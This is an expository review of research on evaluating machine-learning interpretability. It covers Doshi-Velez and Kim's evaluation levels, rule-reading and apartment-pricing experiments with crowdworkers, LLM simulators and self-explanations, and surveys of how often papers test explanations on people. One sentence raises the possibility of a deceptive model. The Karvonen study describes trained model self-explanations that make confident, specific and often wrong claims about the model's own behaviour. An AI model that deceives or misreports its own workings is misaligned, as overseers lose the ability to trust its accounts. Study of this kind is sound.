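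Doshi-Velez and Kim list factors that they expect to matter, so that research can start without the matrix. Several concern cognitive chunks, their name for the basic units of an explanation. Researchers can vary one factor at a time in cheaper human-grounded experiments. The right-hand column shows how each factor applies to the pneumonia example.

| Hypothesised factor | What might vary |
|---|---|
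| Task: global or local | Whether the doctor wants to know how the tree treats patients in general or why it flagged this one |
| Task: area and severity of incompleteness | Whether the tree lacks one known input, such as an X-ray, or the doctor has only a vague worry about safety |
| Task: time constraints | Whether the doctor has seconds at the bedside or hours in an office |
| Task: user expertise | Whether the reader is a lung specialist or a hospital ethicist |
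| Method: form of chunks | Whether the units are raw measurements, concepts such as "respiratory distress", or typical patients |
| Method: number of chunks | How many units the reader has to take in |
| Method: compositionality | Whether the explanation builds new units out of simpler ones |
| Method: interactions between chunks | Whether more fever always raises the risk, or only in some patients |
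| Method: uncertainty | Whether the output is a plain answer or a probability |

Tasks from very different fields may be similar. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, for example, that preventing a medical error at the bedside resembles moderating social media posts, since both require a quick decision about one case. A biologist who spends days studying a large genetic dataset has different needs.

### One definition or several concepts

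Doshi-Velez and Kim give a single definition of interpretability, based on what people find understandable. This seems to conflict with Lipton's view of transparency and post-hoc explanation as "competing notions". Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 preprint does not cite Lipton, but their 2018 book chapter on the same subject does.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition leaves experiments to settle what counts as "understandable". The matrix can also be used to test whether interpretability is one quantity. If a single factor were enough, and every task benefited from it, the methods would rank in the same order on every task. If doctors do best with method A and loan officers with method B, at least two factors matter, and the claim that A is "more interpretable" is incomplete without a specified task.

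There is some early evidence for several factors. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, wrote an algorithm that searches for accurate models and uses experiments with people to decide which are interpretable, instead of an untested proxy such as sparsity. The preferred models tended to do well on different proxies for different datasets, which they took as a sign that different tasks call for different proxies.

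A matrix with several factors can therefore accommodate much of Lipton's view, but not all of it, because its cells record only how useful an explanation is. A proof that training converges may matter to an engineer but have no effect on how well a doctor uses the result. Human-grounded tests are also designed to ignore whether an explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account, which is the distinction Lipton cares about most. Suppose a classifier recognises pneumonia from marks left by one hospital's scanner, but an explanation attributes its answers to cloudy lungs. If the marks and cloudiness usually occur together, people who believe the explanation will predict the classifier's answers well and still be wrong about how it works.

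### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Doshi-Velez and Kim tested some of their method factors with five colleagues in a human-grounded study, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers told participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat, or which medicines suited its symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens and each question concerned a new one, so they had to rely on the explanation. The explanations were short sets of rules that linked conditions such as "rainy" or "grumpy" to kinds of food. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble ones a computer might learn.

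Participants did three tasks: predicting a recommendation from the rules, checking whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and saying whether their verdict on it would change if one condition were different. The third task is less demanding than counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first defined it, in which people have to work out for themselves what change would alter the output.

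The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the relevant conditions recurred, and the number of new cognitive chunks, which in this study meant combinations of conditions. In an example from the earlier experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing". An explicit version defines "windy" on a separate line and then uses the word, while an implicit version spells out the combination each time. The researchers expected explicit definitions to save time.

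They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 150 in each of six experiments. They analysed the answers of 367. They excluded nearly all the others for failing the practice questions, and six for taking more than five minutes over a single question. The table's estimates of the change in response time for correct answers come from the longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

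| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new chunk | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Chunks implicit instead of explicit | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

Going from one new chunk to five added about 20 seconds, and the increases in length added about 10. The effect of chunks was statistically significant in both settings. The effect of length was significant only for medicines according to the published figures, but only for recipes according to the text. Repetition had no significant effect in either setting. Narayanan and colleagues, who had recruited 600 people for the checking task alone, had earlier found that each repetition added about two seconds, which was significant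 for recipes. Repetition may well have a small effect that the later study was too small to detect.

Contrary to the team's hypothesis, explicit definitions slowed people down, as they had in the earlier experiment. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones. Defined terms might instead save time when they recur often or when readers already know them, as a doctor knows "fever" without needing the definition.

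None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a quarter of those for a simulation question with medicines, and less than a fifth with recipes.

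The comparison between chunks and length is not entirely fair, because participants needed every new chunk to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply. The close agreement between recipes and medicines is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the same logical structures in both and changed only the words. The analysis left out more than half the recruits, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at following rules. Lage and colleagues remark that the models were designed with experts in mind, which is a problem because the main attraction of this level of evaluation is that laypeople can do it.

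Still, the study gives engineers some guidance about proxies. Algorithms that learn sets of rules often penalise overlap between the rules, which amounts to penalising repetition. The results suggest that limiting length and new concepts would be better. Lage and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether this would help anyone find errors in a real model.

### Matching methods to uses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, built on Lipton's complaint and the three levels. They argue that researchers optimise narrow technical objectives and then claim broad benefits such as "trust" or "debugging". They prefer to treat explanations like a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither shows the patient's overall health.

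They list four families of technical objective: measuring how much each feature matters, finding a small change that would alter the prediction, approximating the model with a simpler one, and identifying influential training examples. Each can apply to one prediction or to the model more broadly, making eight objectives in total. They also say that users should narrow their aims to something testable. In the paper's worked example, a data scientist who wants to "debug" an image classifier is specifically worried that it detects tennis rackets by looking for a person.

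The team in this example first checks that each explanation does what it is meant to do, for instance that the image patches it marks affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness and place it at the functionally-grounded level. Next the team trains some classifiers on images in which people and rackets usually appear together, and others on images without this pattern. It then measures how much weight the explanations give to the person in each case. Chen and colleagues call this a "simulation evaluation", but it involves no participants and is unrelated to forward simulation. Finally, data scientists use the explanations to pick out the faulty classifiers. If the explanations that scored well on the automatic tests are also the ones that help the data scientists, the team has some grounds for using those tests as proxies next time.

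Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to predict the matrix's untested cells from hidden factors. Chen and colleagues have a more modest aim, and mainly want researchers to establish one connection at a time and to try simpler tools first. They note that in one study of people working with AI advice, showing the model's confidence did about as well as dedicated explanations.

### Explanation by conversation

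All these tests rely on an explanation that researchers can fix before showing it to people. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose explanations that change during a conversation. In what they call agentic interpretability, a large language model (LLM) discusses its own behaviour with a user, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations accordingly. They think this could help people learn concepts that only machines have so far, such as new ideas in chess. They warn that it may miss important behaviour, and that inspecting a model's internals may be more suitable for high-stakes work, especially if the model might be deceptive.

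The user's replies become part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two users will have different conversations, and so will the same user on different days. This makes it hard to reproduce experiments or to tell which part of a conversation helped. Functionally-grounded evaluation is affected most, because without a user there is no explanation to score. A second LLM can play the user, which gives developers quick, cheap feedback, but somebody would have to check that it learns and gets confused as people do.

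The other two levels remain usable if researchers test people after the conversation ends. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user talks to a model, learns that it rates flowery language highly, and then predicts which new answers will get high ratings. This is forward simulation with a conversation in place of a fixed explanation. Where nobody can look up the right answers, researchers can measure performance on the real task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. They could also assign people at random to a conversation or a written explanation and compare the results. Such a trial would show whether conversations help on average, but not whether a particular user's conversation is accurate.

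## Whether the proposed tests work and whether researchers use them

Simulation tests are cheap to run on laypeople, but they are informative only if people who can predict a model's output also make better decisions with its help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments on 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

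### Predicting apartment prices

Participants estimated what Manhattan apartments had sold for, with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these features or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The researchers made the eight-feature model about as accurate and, with one exception, chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

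In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups'.

Despite this skill, these people followed the model's prices for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights (the difference was under 0.1 standard deviations and not significant). They would have gained by following it, because the model alone was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions. They reported being slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (Cohen's d = 0.23), but this difference shrank to 0.07 in the second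 experiment and was not significant.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model handles badly. It priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who saw the model's weights stayed roughly $37,000 closer to this inflated figure, on average, than people who did not. The effect is small, but it goes against the common expectation that transparency helps people catch mistakes. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's prediction, although a follow-up analysis found that people who saw them ended up further from the true price.

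The table shows how much closer people who could see the model's weights stayed to its price for the three-bathroom apartment, in standard deviations calculated from the reported statistics.

| Experiment | Recruits | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before hearing of the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
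| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a message that the layout was unusual | 0.00 (not significant) |

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that New York's high prices had confused people. In the third, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, divided by the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

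### Why visible weights may hide errors

In the third experiment, seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting it. The researchers suggest two reasons: people had already looked closely at each apartment in order to price it, and there was less anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the weights had guessed the inflated price quite accurately. The others had wrongly assumed that the odd layout would lower the model's prediction, so the number on their screen was lower. If anchoring is the reason, then being able to predict the model's output, the skill that a forward simulation test measures, contributed to the mistake.

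Anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because visible weights still did harm in the fourth experiment, where participants did not guess the model's prediction. The researchers favour information overload as an explanation, since people busy with a display of weights may not notice that the apartment is strange. A warning in red text removed the disadvantage of visible weights for the three-bathroom apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it reduced the effect from about 0.35 to 0.17 standard deviations. The remaining effect was not significant, but the warning may not have solved the problem completely.

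Other results fit the overload account less well. If the amount of information were all that mattered, seeing eight weights should have made the unusual layouts much harder to notice than seeing two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of that kind. As one would expect from overload, though, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating ordinary prices.

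### From laypeople to experts

These experiments show that a person can simulate a model well and still use it badly. They do not show how often this happens, or whether it happens to experts. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a warning, and could then use the weights to see why the model's price was too high. But an agent might also distrust a sound model because its weights contradict a rule of thumb. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results could differ for domain experts, data scientists and other kinds of model.

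Transparency did help one group of experts in the study, the researchers themselves. They chose the unusual apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. They were looking for faults in the whole model and had time to do it, while the participants had to price one apartment after another. Doshi-Velez and Kim list all of these differences as task factors, so the result supports their view that researchers should not apply a finding from one task to another without checking that it holds.

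### Language models in place of people

Even tests with laypeople take time and money, so some researchers now use large language models in place of people in simulation tests. A language model called the simulator reads examples of another model's predictions, often with explanations, and predicts that model's output on new inputs. If the simulator predicts more accurately when it gets the explanations, researchers count them as useful.

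Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that simulators can score well without using the explanations. They tested classifiers that sort short texts, such as film reviews by sentiment or biographies by profession. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test inputs, so a simulator that always gave the true label would match it 50% of the time. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Apparently the same texts often mislead both models.

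Explanations added little to this. With the main simulator, the gains from two of the three kinds of explanation were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between settings. Two other simulators gave similar results, and a fourth reversed the pattern. The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", but both methods scored 71.2% on average.

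One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed how this fails by inventing an explanation that only names the predicted class. If the explanation links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon", the simulator can go back to classifying the biographies itself. This empty explanation beat every real method they tested. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms also reveal the classes.

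The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Larger models might also be better at solving the task unaided, which would make them more likely to take the shortcut. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the explained model's errors and on unfamiliar tasks, and comparing the results with those from an explanation that only leaks the labels. They do not claim to have proved that simulators ignore explanations. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator had more to learn.

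### Models that explain their own answers

Language models can also write the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. The volunteers were right 63.4% of the time with GPT-4's explanation and 61.4% without it, a difference of about 14 answers in 700 that could well be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question. Lipton feared something close to this from explanations that merely sound good.

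Language models acting as judges appeared to benefit far more. Across explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so part of the gain may have come from explanations making them more willing to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

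In a follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked what such judges learn from an explanation, using a different judge and questions about short passages. Reasoning that a model wrote before its answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards added only 3 to 4. But the reasoning also helped the judge predict other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 added 24 points for Llama 3 and an average of 18 for the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and question rather than about the model.

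In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) designed a test that a simulator cannot pass just by solving the task. They searched real conversations for surprising behaviour, edited the prompts and measured what changed. The simulator reads the original conversation and has to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the error in 1 of 30.

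The models' own explanations did not help simulators predict this. Karvonen and colleagues then used the results of such experiments to train two models to explain their behaviour. The trained explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training the models to answer yes or no about a particular edit worked much better and carried over to new kinds of prompts. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the models had probably learned general patterns in their behaviour without any special access to their own workings.

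The team also tried three tools that read a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, but none helped an AI agent predict the effects of the edits. The tools' descriptions often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues note that other researchers got a positive result for self-explanations of decisions about tables of data, so the outcome may depend heavily on the task.

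These tests involve no people, so they are functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, and the simulator's score is only a proxy. The January comparison between judges and volunteers gives little support for this proxy. But if the intended user is an AI system, such as an agent that audits other models, testing that agent on its real task would be the equivalent of application-grounded evaluation, although Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability in terms of what humans understand.

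### How often researchers test explanations on people

Two surveys give very different figures for how often researchers involve people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh and colleagues, 2025) found human tests in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences.

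Most of the gap probably comes from how the papers were selected and checked. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would miss a user study mentioned only in the body of a paper. Their total may also include many papers that use a word like "interpretable" in passing. Moshkovitz and colleagues also started with keywords, but had a language model pick out the papers mainly about explainability and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. For papers of that kind, 11% is likely to be the better estimate. It is still rough, because the team checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and disagreed with 3, a 12% error rate that is large relative to an estimate of 11%.

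In the same set, 77% of papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but the language model did not judge whether the tests were any good. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass one test of faithfulness for saliency maps and fail another.

They also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a project. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble interpreting the results or explaining them to users. Four had run a user study. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. When choosing a method, 18 were influenced by ease of use and 10 by rigorous research behind it. Yet 26 of the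 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

This group is small, and 24 of its members were academics, so we can learn little about industry from it. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more likely to respond. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that explanations help, since GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident but barely more accurate.

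### Validating proxies one task at a time

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a narrower version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule about proxies, in which researchers validate a property such as sparsity separately for each task. They do not expect every researcher to run a user study. The apartment experiments show why each task needs its own validation. When the weights were visible, people were better at simulating models with fewer features, so the number of features is a reasonable proxy for simulation in that setting. It would have been a poor proxy for how well people corrected the model's worst errors.

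Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to putting definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. One is that many current methods are misleading, so researchers should discard them before building theories on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want to set clear goals and tests for future methods, not to prove theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now. They reply that neglecting principles is short-sighted, but this is hard to assess without knowing how much the quick methods help. Their survey cannot settle that, because so many respondents had no way to check.

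The third objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer this one more convincingly. Engineers who tried a new network could see at once whether it made fewer mistakes on a shared test, so they could discard bad ideas even when nobody understood why they failed, but there is no comparable score for explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask for a pause in developing methods, and they mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to someone. They largely exempt work on the insides of networks that aims only at scientific understanding, which would cover part of mechanistic interpretability.
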